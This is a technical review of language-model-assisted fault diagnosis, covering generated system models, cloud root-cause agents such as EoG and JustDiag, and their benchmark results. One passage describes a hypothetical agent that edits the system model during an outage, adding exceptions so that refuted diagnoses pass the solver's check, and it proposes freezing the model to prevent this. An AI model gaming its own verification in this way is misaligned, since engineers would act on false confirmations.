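Real sensors are noisy, so a residual is almost never exactly zero, and someone has to decide how large a value counts as a fault. The test also covers only what the equations describe. A leak missing from the equations will still produce a nonzero residual, but the program will attribute it to one of the listed parts.

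### Why an exact program should do the calculation

In *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?*, Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues tested whether language models could do these calculations themselves on 23 circuits made of adders, multipliers and logic gates. The largest had 15 components and up to 165 minimal diagnoses. The models had to find the redundant sets, use the readings to find the conflicts, and then turn the conflicts into minimal diagnoses.

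OpenAI's o3-mini had an average F1 of 0.917 for conflicts and 0.784 for diagnoses. Its scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.32, and accuracy on diagnoses fell as the circuits grew. The models also did badly when a circuit was healthy and had no conflicts.

Each step received correct inputs regardless of the model's previous answer, so the scores don't include errors carried over from earlier steps. If a model working on the multiplier circuit overlooked the conflict {M1, M3, A1, A2} and passed its answer on, even a perfect next step would return {M1}, {M2} and {A1}, although M2 can't be the only fault.

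The published prompt contains an error of this sort. Its worked example, based on the multiplier circuit, swaps the labels of the two adders in the equations but not in the answer. The answer therefore presents M1, M2 and A1 as a redundant set, although the equations given for them have three unknowns and leave no equation to spare. If the models were given the example in this form, the error may have lowered their scores.

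There is little reason to have language models list diagnoses, even though current ones would probably score much higher than those in the study, which date from 2024 and January 2025. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues got their answer key from existing software, the Fault Diagnosis Toolbox and a hitting-set program, which gives the same correct answer on every run. A language model's list would need checking, and the program that checks it could have produced the list itself. The researchers conclude that language models don't replace diagnosis algorithms, and suggest having the model call specialised programs instead. Letting a model write its own code may not be enough, since 4o-mini could do that and still came last at finding redundant sets.

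### Models from diagrams and manuals

Language models may be more useful for writing the equations. In Merkelbach, Diedrich and colleagues (2024), *Using Multi-Modal LLMs to Create Models for Fault Diagnosis*, GPT-4 reads a plant diagram showing tanks, pumps, valves and sensors. It lists the parts and their connections, identifies the sensors, writes the equations, matches them to the sensors and possible faults, and formats the result for the Fault Diagnosis Toolbox. A person still has to supply the variable names, physical assumptions and faults of interest.

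The method produced usable models of systems with one, three and four water tanks. GPT-4 may mark a connection as "unclear", and later steps omit these connections because Merkelbach and colleagues prefer an incomplete model to a wrong one. They warn that the method doesn't yet generalise beyond water tanks and similar equipment.

They suggest generating many models and keeping those that run and can distinguish most of the faults. But a model can meet both conditions and still be wrong, because its ability to distinguish faults depends on which variables appear in which equations, not on the formulas. If GPT-4 wrote that the flow out of a tank is proportional to the water level rather than to its square root, the redundant sets would stay the same. The error would show up only when someone ran the model on data from a healthy tank and got residuals far from zero.

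System models can also come from long manuals. In *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) used GPT-4o to model an emergency cooling system from a decommissioned nuclear reactor. A dynamic master logic model breaks the system's goal down into functions, subfunctions, components and the conditions each component must meet to count as working. AND and OR gates show whether a function needs all the items below it or just one.

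The software builds the model from the top down. For each layer, it finds the ten most relevant passages in the documents, gives them to GPT-4o with the items already accepted, and asks for that layer in a fixed format. A program then checks the format and the identifiers. In each of five runs, GPT-4o found every goal, function and subfunction in an expert reference model but missed one to three components and a few success conditions.

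The gates between subfunctions and components were harder to get right, and between 4 and 11 percent were wrong. These errors matter because a program calculates the diagnosis directly from the gates. Suppose either of two pumps can cool the reactor, but the model has an AND gate, which requires both. If one pump fails and cooling continues, the true claim that the pump is broken will contradict the model. If the plant really needs both pumps but the model has an OR gate, the program will reject one broken pump as the cause of lost cooling.

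Marandi and colleagues combine all these errors in an integrity score out of 100. The score averaged 90.4 when GPT-4o expanded one item at a time and 86.4 when it expanded 15 at once. It depends on how heavily the formula penalises structural errors. For one group of models, three penalty settings gave averages of 86.5, 89.0 and 90.7. The score is therefore better for comparing methods than for deciding whether a model is safe to use. The source document was also a reliability study of the plant, which probably describes dependencies more clearly than an ordinary manual.

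Marandi and colleagues estimate that the method cuts the work from months to days. *Agentic LLMs for Scalable, Verifiable System Health Digital Twins* (Norton, Pattipati and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings for models in the style of TEAMS, a long-established diagnosis program. These models link each way a part can fail to the tests that would detect it, and can account for delays, operating modes and unreliable tests. Language-model agents extract the links from manuals, schematics and failure tables, and an expert has to approve the result.

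Norton and colleagues report up to 80 percent less engineering work. They also cite an earlier study in which modelling was 17 times faster, with 92 percent accuracy and 91 percent completeness. Six of the seven authors work for Qualtech Systems, which sells TEAMS, so an independent test would be welcome. Even at 91 percent completeness, a reviewer has to notice what is missing from the model, which is harder than spotting a mistake in what it contains.

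### Service maps and program code

A service map, which a monitoring tool can draw from recorded requests, is the closest thing software has to a wiring diagram. The map might show that the catalogue service calls the database, but a solver also needs a description of what the catalogue service does when that call fails, such as returning an error, trying again or using an old copy of the data. This behaviour is usually specified in the code.

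*PRAXIS* combines a service map with a graph of each service's code. Each node in the code graph is a block of code with one entry and one exit, and each link shows that one block calls another, passes data to it or decides whether it runs. A language model moves through both graphs step by step and reads only the code near its current position.

In one test, an outside database returned empty results. The recommendation service kept retrying without logging any errors, so the only alert was for slow responses, and no trace showed that the service depended on the database. The agent found the retry loop in the code, followed it to the database and identified the storage fault there.

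The benchmark has 30 incidents based on real outages. The version with GPT-5-Codex named exactly the right service or resource in 73.9 percent of runs and explained the underlying fault correctly in 61.5 percent. Without the code, it explained the fault correctly in only 12.9 percent of runs. With the code as plain files, it did so in 32.7 percent, so the graph accounted for much of the benefit.

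*PRAXIS* almost never solved incidents caused by deployment settings or overloaded machines, because its graphs include neither. When a fault left no clear signal in the application, the agent tended to blame healthy code. Program analysis can also miss connections that a program makes only while running. If a link is missing, the agent can reach the component with the symptom but not the one with the fault.

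### Causal links from data and from general knowledge

Causal discovery can infer the links from telemetry, but an outage rarely provides enough data. Gopal and Krishnan note that OpenRCA's half-hour windows contain about 30 readings per metric, one per minute. If a slow database causes errors within seconds, both changes appear in the same reading and the data don't show which came first.

One could also ask a language model which causal links are plausible. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 open-weight models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether one variable directly causes the other, and gave their confidence, for each pair of variables in six published causal graphs on subjects from medicine to coal gasification.

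| True relation in the published graph | Models claimed a direct link from A to B | Share of these errors with confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| A affects B only through other variables | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Any other relation, or none | 28.2% | 78.4% |

In the shop, the first kind of error would be a direct link from the database to the front end, skipping the orders service. The second would be a link from the front end's errors to the orders service, when the errors spread the other way. The last row has the lowest error rate, but it has far more pairs than the others, so it accounts for about nine in ten of the false links.

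The models' stated confidence didn't help find the errors. For the larger models, its average AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Kumar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.77 by asking each question with five different prompts and using the share of matching answers as the confidence. With only six graphs, though, the improvement over stated confidence wasn't statistically significant. Keeping only links with at least 80 percent support removed 45 percent of the links and raised the share of correct ones from 25 to 33 percent.

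Some of the "errors" may be reasonable, because each published graph reflects its creator's choice of detail. Larger models may also do better. But the results are a good reason to treat a language model's links as suggestions until traces, code or an experiment support them.

### Rules mined from labelled incidents

Records of past failures can supply the fault models that service maps lack. Gopal and Krishnan mined rules from 70 labelled failures in one of two deployments of OpenRCA's online market. GPT-5.2 had found a chain of evidence for each failure after being told the correct answer, and they had it turn these chains into general rules for recognising each type of fault. Each rule had to cite a specific reading, log or trace, and a final step merged the rules for each fault type.

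They then gave the rules to an agent diagnosing 78 failures in the other deployment. Every version of the agent in this table had the same evidence, tools and instructions, apart from the rules and a few passages about how to use them:

| Rules given to the agent | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 11 (14.10%) |
| Written from the names of faults and metrics only | 15 (19.23%) |
| Written by people with a coding assistant | 19 (24.36%) |
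| Mined from labelled failures | 28 (35.90%) |

The second row is a control that tests whether any sensible-looking rules would help. The mined rules clearly beat having no rules. They also led the control and the handwritten rules on fully correct answers, but those leads could be due to chance. The mined rules clearly beat the control on a measure that gives partial credit.

The control rules were based on general knowledge of how faults usually look. Of their 180 references to metrics, 53 were to metrics that never showed an anomaly in the evidence available to the agent, compared with 1 of 168 for the mined rules. A language model may correctly predict that a memory fault raises memory use but fail to identify which of a system's hundreds of metrics will show the increase.

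Mining the rules required a label giving the true cause of each of the 70 failures, and a wrong label could easily produce a wrong rule. OpenRCA had these labels, but a company with five serious outages a year would need 14 years to collect as many. The two deployments also have the same layout and the same list of possible faults, so the experiment doesn't test whether the rules would work on a different system. The rules are also text for a language model, so someone would have to translate them into logic before a solver could use them.

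### How a missing cache refutes the true cause

Suppose the shop's team adds a cache between the catalogue service C and the database D, and nobody updates the system model. At 14:02, D goes down. The orders service O has no cache, so it returns errors, and so does the front end F. C answers every request from its cache and stays healthy.

An agent reads the timeouts in O's log and correctly proposes that D is down. The service map comes from a month of traces, many from before the change, so the program enters "C calls D" as a fact. The solver then finds the same contradiction as in the earlier example, among four statements: D is down, C calls D, C returns errors if it calls D during an outage, and C returned no errors.

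The checker rejects the true cause and accepts "O is crashing", which is consistent with the model and implies the errors in O and F. An engineer who trusts this result will roll back O's latest release, and customers will keep seeing errors.

The solver's logic is valid, but its output doesn't show which of the four statements is false. In this case the false statement is "C calls D", because C's requests stopped at the cache. If C still sent D a few requests in the background, "C calls D" would be true, and the rule about C's errors would be false instead.

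To fix the model, the modeller can add a condition to the rule so that C returns errors only if its cache can't answer:

down(D) ∧ calls(C, D) ∧ ¬cached(C) → err(C)

If the cache's performance wasn't recorded, the program should report "undetermined" and request that data. If the cache answered every query, the diagnoses "D is down" and "O is crashing" both pass the check, and a test query sent directly to D would distinguish them. The corrected model settles fewer cases than the old one because C's health alone no longer rules out the database.

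### How a false link lets the wrong cause pass

Now suppose O really is crashing and D is fine. A language model built the system model from the shop's documents and added a backwards link in which errors in F cause errors in O. It also listed errors in F as a permitted cause of errors in O.

If an agent blames F, a solver with the correct model would refute the diagnosis, because a fault in F can't make O fail. With the link backwards, a crash in F implies errors in both F and O but does not imply that C fails. The false diagnosis therefore passes the consistency test and implies all the symptoms.

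The model still contains the correct rule that errors in O cause errors in F, so each set of errors can now explain the other, even if nothing is broken. This mistake is fairly easy to find by running the solver on telemetry from a known outage while assuming that every component works. If the solver doesn't report a contradiction, the model allows failures without a cause.

False links can also rule out true causes. If the model wrongly includes a link from D to a mail service that doesn't use the database, a healthy mail service will count as evidence against any real outage of D.

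### Validation and drift

Marandi and colleagues could measure their model's errors because they had an expert model to compare it with. Most teams that generate a model do so because they don't have an expert one, so they have to test the generated model against the system's behaviour.

A modeller can first test the model on telemetry from an ordinary day, assuming that everything works. If the telemetry contradicts the model, the model is wrong about healthy behaviour, as with the faulty formula for the water tank. The modeller can then use telemetry from past outages, which under the model should contradict the assumption that nothing is broken and be consistent with the known cause.

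The shop's old model could pass all of these. On an ordinary day D is up, so the rule about its outages never applies. In an outage from before the change, C had no cache, so it did fail. To find the error, someone would have to take down the database in an up-to-date copy of the shop, with the cache already filled. Fault injection is therefore useful for testing the model as well as the diagnosis.

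The cache is also an example of drift, which happens when a system changes and its model doesn't. Some models are quick to rebuild. *PRAXIS* regenerated all its code graphs in under two minutes and takes a fresh copy of the service map when an alert arrives. Merkelbach and colleagues propose generating a new model whenever the plant's documentation changes, although this won't help if a technician moves a pipe and nobody updates the diagram.

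For equipment, Norton and colleagues recommend keeping a separate version of the model for each configuration in a fleet, so that nobody diagnoses one aircraft with the model for another. When a repair fails or a part breaks in an unfamiliar way, their system raises a request to update the model. Agents propose a change based on the service reports, and an expert decides whether to accept it. In the shop, the failed rollback of O would justify such a request.

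### When one language model writes both the diagnosis and the system model

A check is much weaker if the same language model writes both the hypothesis and the system model. For example, it may write a system model in which the orders service wrongly depends on the front end, and later diagnose a front-end fault as the cause of errors in the orders service. The solver will confirm the diagnosis because the system model contains the same mistake.

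Using a different language model should help, but different models can share a misconception. In Kumar and colleagues' study, agreement among the five larger models had an AUROC of 0.70, which is far too low for a reliable test. Traces, source code and deployment files are better for an independent check because they record the system itself.

The mined OpenRCA rules raise a related concern, because GPT-5.2 made the original diagnoses, checked them for mistakes and wrote the rules. Gopal and Krishnan had two engineers review a sample of its judgements about those mistakes, and the engineers mostly agreed. But the engineers had also seen the correct answers, so hindsight could have misled them too. The test on the second deployment supports the rules more strongly, since none of that deployment's failures were used to mine them.

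An agent that can edit the system model during an outage can rescue any refuted hypothesis by adding an exception. For example, it could add that C has a cache, which would be right for the shop above but wrong for a shop without one, and the solver would accept it in both cases. It would be safer to freeze the model before the investigation starts, and to accept a change only after finding the new part in a source the agent didn't write, such as the deployment settings.

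### Diagnosis without a graph

Diagnosing a fault without a graph avoids the errors a wrong graph causes. The simplest way is to blame the component with the most unusual readings, but this can pick the wrong component because a fault's effects can grow as they spread. Suppose a service calls a backend k times in a row for each request. If every call takes Δ longer, the service takes kΔ longer. Its normal variation is only √k times the backend's, because independent variations partly cancel out. The service's delay therefore looks √k times as unusual as the backend's, or four times for 16 calls.

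*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) separates two kinds of metric. Internal metrics, such as processor and memory use, describe a component's own state. External metrics, such as response time and error rate, are visible to its callers. A broken component should look unusual on both, while one that only suffers from another's fault should look unusual on external metrics alone. The method, CIE, scores each metric by how many standard deviations its peak is above or below its normal average, then ranks components by the sum of their largest internal and largest external scores.

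On 735 injected failures in three demonstration applications, CIE ranked the right component first 68 percent of the time and took about 8 milliseconds per failure. The best of the 12 other methods learned a causal graph from each failure's data and ranked the right component first 56 percent of the time. Four methods that had the real dependencies scored 10 percent or less, though one of those scores covers only part of the data. The methods also differ in how they measure unusual readings, and some of those measures gave many components the same score, so the low results don't show that the graphs were useless.

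Pham proves that a stricter version of CIE, which uses the smaller of the two scores instead of their sum, ranks the root cause first under certain conditions. One condition is that a fault in one component doesn't disturb another's internal metrics. Retries and shared machines can break this condition, and it did not hold in about a third of the test cases. The proof also excludes network faults, which made up another third. CIE needs the failure's start time as input, and Pham chose its settings on the test data, so its accuracy on a new system may be lower.

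CIE has no link between D and C, so the missing cache couldn't cause an error in its ranking. If the outage made D's disk activity or memory use jump, D would probably rank near the top. If D's activity dropped to zero instead, CIE could miss the drop, because it mainly detects peaks. It also can't refute a diagnosis or show how a fault spread, and it always ranks some component first, even if the real cause isn't on its list.

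Because CIE is quick, an engineer could run it alongside the solver as a second opinion. If the solver refutes the component CIE ranks first, the rules about that component are a sensible place to look for an error in the system model.

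## Hybrid systems for cloud incidents

Several recent systems for diagnosing cloud failures split the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The language model interprets the evidence, while the program chooses what to read next, keeps the records or restricts the possible answers. This can make an investigation more orderly, but hardly any of these tools check the final diagnosis against a model of the cloud system.

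### How EoG works

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) begins by studying how ordinary agents fail on cloud incidents. Many agents never looked at the faulty component, even when the dependency graph linked it to the component with the symptom. Rearranging the investigations to lead from the symptom towards the cause, without adding any information, improved the agents' scores over repeated runs by 14 to 70 percent.

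Their own system, EoG (Explanations over Graphs), leaves the language model fewer decisions. It uses a dependency graph of services, running copies of services and configuration settings, and works as follows:

1. A language model picks a time window and the first suspects from the alerts, recent events and configuration changes. The program puts the suspects on a to-do list.
2. The program takes one component off the list and collects its logs, metrics and traces, the names of its neighbours, and any messages from them.
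3. The language model reads only this material and labels the component as healthy, an origin of the failure, a symptom of something else, or undecided. It also states which neighbours explain the trouble and can suggest up to two more components to examine.
4. If the label has changed, the program sends the new label to the component's neighbours and puts them back on the list.
5. The program repeats this until the list is empty or the budget runs out. If a component's label keeps flipping, the program sets it to undecided, so that the loop always ends.
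6. The program collects the origins and drops any that lie downstream of another origin. The ones left are the diagnosis.

Under the prompt's instructions, the language model should call a component an origin only if something in it, such as its configuration or software version, changed before the trouble began. This rule is a small fault model written in plain English. It's sensible because many outages start with a change, but an expired security certificate can bring down a service that nobody has changed.

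The last step shortens the list of origins but doesn't confirm that they explain every alert. If two unrelated faults occur and the language model recognises only one, the program will return that one. A consistency-based program with a good system model would still find a contradiction, because the other fault's symptoms would have no cause. EoG's final report is meant to explain each alert, but a language model writes it.

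### The flash sale

Jha and colleagues illustrate EoG with a chain of four services. A front end calls a gateway, which calls a processor, which calls a database. The dependency graph lacks the link from the gateway to the processor. During a flash sale, traffic rises, and retries add to it at each step until the database runs out of memory. Users see errors, and an alert fires on the gateway.

EoG starts at the gateway, where traces show failed calls to the processor. The language model adds the missing link and labels the gateway a symptom. The processor's logs show timeouts on calls to the database, so the processor is a symptom too. The database's log contains an out-of-memory error, which looks like a classic root cause, and the language model labels the database an origin.

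An agent that stopped here would recommend restarting the database, which would help only until its memory filled up again. EoG examines the database again, this time with traffic metrics as well as error logs. Requests from the processor are 30 percent above normal, so the language model relabels the database as a symptom of overload. EoG then finds that the processor is receiving 25 percent more traffic from the gateway, and that the gateway is receiving 20 percent more from the front end. The front end's logs show the flash sale, and EoG names the front end as the origin.

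The correction depended on the traffic metrics. If the second look at the database had returned the same error logs as the first, the language model would have had little basis for changing its diagnosis. The answer is also debatable. A shop that holds flash sales should expect the extra traffic, and an engineer might reasonably blame a database that can't handle 30 percent more requests. EoG's rule about changes favours the sale as the root cause.

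In the shop from earlier sections, EoG would do better than the agent that blamed the database D and overlooked the healthy catalogue service C. Once D had the label "origin", the program would add D's neighbours, including C, to the list. The language model would label C healthy, and the program would send that label to D and examine D again. The language model would then at least have the evidence that refutes a total outage of D. But it could still keep its diagnosis, because the program has no rule that C must fail when D is down.

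### Results on ITBench

Jha and colleagues tested EoG on 35 scenarios from ITBench, a benchmark of IT incidents, with three runs per scenario. They compared it with an agent that ran its own investigation using the same data tools, plus Python and the command line. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for naming the right components. "Any run" gives credit if at least one of the three succeeds, and "most runs" requires at least two.

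| Model | Ordinary agent, any run | Ordinary agent, most runs | EoG, any run | EoG, most runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.9 | 8.6 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.6 | 28.6 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6 | 74.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 |

The ordinary agent's results varied a lot between runs, while EoG's were much steadier. An engineer can't easily tell during an outage which of three answers is right, so the "most runs" score matters more. The paper's headline figure, a sevenfold average gain, needs some care because it averages four ratios that range from 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to about 14 for GPT-OSS-120B.

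With GPT-5.1, EoG also raised the score for describing what went wrong from 10.0 to 83.0 over most runs. A language model graded each explanation by comparing it with the recorded cause.

Without messages between neighbours, EoG with GPT-5.1 still found 82.9 percent of the root causes in most runs, compared with 88.6 percent with messages. So the orderly walk through the graph accounts for most of the improvement. Messages helped weaker models more. The small GPT-OSS-20B improved by 64 percent in relative terms, from a base of 40.0.

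In another test, the researchers described EoG's algorithm to an ordinary agent and told it to follow the steps itself. Gemini 3 Flash found the cause in at least one run for 71.4 percent of scenarios. It never succeeded in most runs of any scenario, whereas without these instructions it had done so in 74.3 percent. Jha and colleagues conclude that keeping track of the list, the messages and the diagnosis at once overwhelms the model.

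That's plausible, but a score of exactly zero is odd. If each run had the same independent chance of success, about nine of the 35 scenarios should have had two or more successes by luck. Something else, such as crashed runs, may have contributed.

### Labels instead of probabilities

EoG's messages are inspired by belief propagation, which calculates posterior probabilities in a Bayesian network by passing numbers between neighbouring nodes. EoG instead passes labels and summaries of evidence. It uses no failure rates or likelihoods and assigns no probability to the origin it names.

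Belief propagation also guards against echoes by leaving out of each message whatever the receiving neighbour has just sent. In EoG, a node sends the same label to every neighbour. Suppose the language model labels D an origin on weak evidence. The orders service O receives this label and becomes a "symptom of D". D then receives O's label, which looks like support from a separate source. This is the double counting described earlier, with words instead of numbers.

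Jha and colleagues state that EoG finds the right origins if the relevant data are available, the language model judges each component correctly, and the links lead from the alerts to the cause. The program keeps the search orderly but doesn't ensure that the model's individual judgements are correct.

### JustDiag and its records

JustDiag, the system from Bi and colleagues that keeps a running record of its investigation, also preserves the explanations that lost. A coordinating agent sends questions to expert agents for areas such as storage and networks, and stores their answers as separate records:

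- Evidence is an observation, with its source and its place in that source.
- A finding is what an expert concludes from one or more pieces of evidence.
- A hypothesis is a proposed root cause, with a status such as "current best" or "rejected".
- A claim is a smaller statement that helps to test a hypothesis, such as "connections rose before the load did".
- An assessment is an expert's verdict that the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient.

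The system also records unresolved conflicts, missing evidence and the next checks to make. It ranks the hypotheses by adding up the verdicts on their claims:

Score(h) = Σ (support − contradiction)

Each verdict's weight is the expert's stated confidence multiplied by 1.5, 1 or 0.75, depending on the claim's priority. Bi and colleagues write that the score isn't a calibrated posterior probability and that the graph of records is "not a proof object". An earlier version aimed at complete proofs, but they gave that up because real incidents rarely supply a single clean chain of logic from the observations to the cause.

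The score can't be read as a probability, because asking the same question again raises it even without new evidence. In one published case, a flood of connections had overwhelmed a server, and the correct hypothesis scored 67.27. A single claim, that connections rose first, contributed 23.85 of that. One verdict can add at most 1.5, so the experts must have endorsed the claim at least 16 times.

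JustDiag marked that case "stalled", kept two alternatives on record and requested one more check to separate the leading explanations. These records clearly helped here, since a version of the system without them had marked the case resolved and attributed it to the disk.

In another case, JustDiag attributed the incident to heavy disk writing, but according to the engineers, a burst of network traffic had exhausted a server. JustDiag marked the case "resolved", with every claim assessed and no important conflicts. The only alternatives it considered were a processor problem and a memory problem. Because network traffic wasn't among the initial hypotheses, the comparison couldn't select the engineers' explanation.

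Bi and colleagues compared the two versions on 66 incidents from a large data centre. Gemini 3 Flash made the diagnoses and GPT-5.4 graded them:

| | Without the records | JustDiag |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 51.0 | 57.7 |
| Process score | 44.0 | 50.5 |
| Completed cases | 65 | 62 |
| Average time per case | 316 seconds | 457 seconds |

The outcome score covers the final diagnosis, including whether it is correct and supported by evidence. The process score covers how well the records handle evidence, alternatives, contradictions and uncertainty. A model assigns both scores, guided by engineers' accounts, and both the scores and the accounts may be wrong.

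Bi and colleagues interpret the drop in completed cases as a sign that JustDiag avoids closing cases too soon. The connection flood fits that interpretation, but JustDiag stalled on only three cases, too few to show that it stalls on the ones that should stay open. It still marked 61 of the 66 cases as fully resolved, with an average outcome score of 57.7 out of 100, so it probably closes too many.

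In a smaller test on ten cases, removing the links from findings to evidence cut the process score from 53.8 to 35.4, while the outcome score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. The agent could still write a fairly good diagnosis, but a reviewer would have had trouble tracing it back to the evidence.

### Three other divisions of labour

*Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent work from broad explanations towards specific ones. A graph connects symptoms, evidence and hypotheses, and a program moves to the next level of detail only when the leading hypothesis has enough supporting evidence and is ahead of the runner-up by a set margin of confidence. If new evidence makes a broader hypothesis lose its lead, the program deletes the more specific hypotheses built on it and returns to the broader level.

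In one incident at the computer maker Lenovo, the agents first concluded that the filesystem was read-only. They then used system logs to trace the read-only state to corrupted data in the filesystem. An agent without the program's rules might well have stopped at the first answer.

On 150 Lenovo incidents, Graph of States matched the recorded cause 70.67 percent of the time, compared with 34.00 percent for the best alternative. When related answers also counted, the figures were 88.00 and 86.67 percent. So the other agents usually found the right area, and Graph of States did better by identifying the specific cause. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since agents working alone could retrieve data only five times. The researchers tested the graph and the program separately only on medical cases, where removing either cut exact matches from 31.88 to 12.32 percent.

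*EviRCA* uses a program to read the telemetry. The program compares each metric with its component's normal behaviour, looks for failed or slow calls and bursts of log messages, and writes a short "evidence card" for each anomaly. The language model can inspect the cards and the data behind them through fixed tools, but it can't run its own code.

The code also applies a rule about shared machines. It treats the machine as the likely cause if several of its services slow down together, and a single service as the likely cause if that one slows down while its neighbours stay healthy. Similar reasoning ruled out the shop's database. On OpenRCA's telecom system, accuracy dropped by 37.3 percentage points without the rule.

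EviRCA answered 40.6 to 43.9 percent of OpenRCA's questions correctly with two models, while the older agents scored at most 15.2 percent with the same models. The code had missed the faulty component in only 22.5 percent of EviRCA's failures on single-fault incidents. In most of the other failures, the language model had the evidence but misjudged it, often by choosing a component further downstream with a more dramatic anomaly. A consistency check could catch some of these errors.

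*NeSy-Edge* (Ye, Lapkovskis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for small computers at the edge of a network. The system turns log messages into standard event types, counts them minute by minute and learns a causal graph from the counts. It penalizes links less during learning if past incidents support them, so those links are more likely to stay in the graph. It then prompts the language model to use only the links in this graph. If the graph and similar past cases point to the same cause, the system gives the diagnosis without calling the model.

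Ye and colleagues reworded the log messages to make diagnosis harder. At the highest level of rewording on OpenStack, a cloud platform, NeSy-Edge identified 76 percent of causes, compared with 55 percent for a language model with access to past cases and 42 percent for one without.

Agreement between the graph and the past cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same store of past incidents shapes the graph's links and supplies the cases. A mistaken conclusion from an old outage could therefore appear in both. The two would then agree on the wrong cause, and the program would skip the large model when its diagnosis might have helped.

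### Which checks the systems perform

The five checks from the beginning of this reference show how much these systems leave untested:

| System | Does the evidence exist? | Is the diagnosis consistent with a model? | Does it imply the symptoms? | How probable is it? | Does an intervention confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoG | Program fetches the data, model cites it | No | No | No | No |
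| JustDiag | Program checks that links lead to records | Model judges contradictions | No | Ranking only | No |
| Graph of States | Agents record it in a graph | Model judges contradictions | No | Agents' confidence only | No |
| EviRCA | Code extracts it | No | No | No | No |
| NeSy-Edge | Mostly code extracts it | Prompt limits the causal links | No | No | No |

EviRCA has the strongest evidence, because its code produces the cards and takes the fault's start time directly from them. The language model can still misinterpret a card. In JustDiag, a program can confirm that a finding refers to an existing record, but an expert agent wrote the description in that record.

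None of the five gives a solver both the diagnosis and rules for what each component should do. JustDiag records a contradiction when a language model decides that two statements conflict. OntoAct, the agent for simulated factories, comes closer to a formal check because its program compares each hypothesis with expected readings.

Jha and colleagues avoid interventions because a wrong repair during an outage can do damage. NeSy-Edge recommends repairs, but the tests compared its recommendations with recorded answers without carrying out the repairs on a live system.

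### A test of simpler agents

Hybrid systems need to outperform a capable model investigating by itself. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for an earlier generation of diagnostic agents, and the simple agents performed better. All five researchers had also worked on JustDiag, so they were not obviously opposed to structure.

They drew on eight public datasets, screened 542 failures for problems such as contradictory labels or missing evidence, and selected 90. They compared three kinds of method. Simple agents left the investigation to the model. Published agents followed procedures their designers had built in, such as fixed stages or votes between experts. Statistical and causal methods used no language model.

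Each method ranked the components likely to be faulty, and its score is the share of cases in which its first choice was right. The agents' scores are averages over up to three models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Method | Kind | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Simple | 77.2% |
| Agent that writes database queries | Simple | 72.8% |
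| One call with a package of evidence | Simple | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action | Published | 53.3% |
| RCAgent | Published | 49.3% |
| RCA-Agent | Published | 43.3% |
| NSigma, the best statistical method | No language model | 38.9% |
| DecompRCA | Published | 28.5% |
| mABC | Published | 15.6% |

One case shows how a fixed procedure can go wrong. A configuration fault cut off an online shop's inventory service, so the cart service's calls to it failed. The inventory service reported no errors because no requests reached it, but the cart's log contained hundreds of refused connections to the inventory service.

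Codex and the database agent found those log lines and identified the inventory service as the root cause. Flow-of-Action and mABC identified the cart instead. Flow-of-Action had selected a general procedure that doesn't include reading logs. mABC followed the calls that services received, so it never reached a service that had stopped receiving them.

The comparison put Flow-of-Action at a disadvantage. It normally uses the fault type in the alert to choose a procedure, but the comparison left this information out because it would have given away much of the answer. Without it, Flow-of-Action with GPT-6 Luna used the same general procedure in 69 of the 90 cases.

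Bi and colleagues also measured what share of each agent's model calls the program makes regardless of the model's output. The simple agents had no such fixed calls, while in the published agents they made up between about a tenth and all of the total. Among the published agents, those with a smaller share of fixed calls weren't reliably more accurate. The researchers didn't remove the fixed steps from any agent to see whether it improved, so these steps may not be the main reason for the gap.

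### Accuracy and checkability

The study didn't test EoG, JustDiag, Graph of States or NeSy-Edge, and it left out EviRCA because EviRCA needs a hand-written description of each new system. So it doesn't show that a simple agent would beat any of them. However, JustDiag's outside competitors were RCAgent and Flow-of-Action, and EviRCA's main competitor was RCA-Agent. All three competitors lost to simple agents in the study, so beating them is now only weak evidence for JustDiag and EviRCA.

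EviRCA's results may also conflict less with the study's than they seem to. In the study's single-call method, a program selects the evidence and the model then reasons about it freely, much as in EviRCA. That method beat every published agent on average. Using a program to prepare the evidence seems to work reasonably well, but it is riskier to let the program dictate the order of the reasoning.

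These results measure only whether each method named the right component. The study didn't check the explanations, so its scores can't reveal ungrounded diagnoses like those in OpenRCA 2.0.

An investigation can produce a checkable result without following a fixed procedure. Codex could choose its own steps and then write its diagnosis in the kind of form described earlier, so that a solver could test it. This would keep the freedom that seems to help accuracy. I think this is a more promising use of structure than telling a good model which log to open next.

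Records of the investigation still have some value in that arrangement. If the solver can't decide between two causes, JustDiag's list of alternatives and missing evidence gives an engineer somewhere to start. But an agent could also write that list at the end of the investigation, and a program could check the list's references to the telemetry.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

EoG's results suggest that they do, though how strongly depends on the measure. Its score over most runs was 77.5 points higher than the ordinary agent's with GPT-5.1, but only 17.8 points higher with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini had much less room to improve, however. EoG removed about 85 percent of GPT-5.1's shortfall from a perfect score and 69 percent of Gemini's, so the benefit shrinks by this measure too, but far less.

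Newer models may have narrowed the gap further. Jha and colleagues built their ordinary agent on Codex, which later came first in the study of simple agents. That study included five ITBench cases, and Codex named the right component in 80 percent of its attempts at them, averaged over two newer models. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study used different scoring. In May 2026, frontier models still scored below 50 percent on Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark built on the same dataset.

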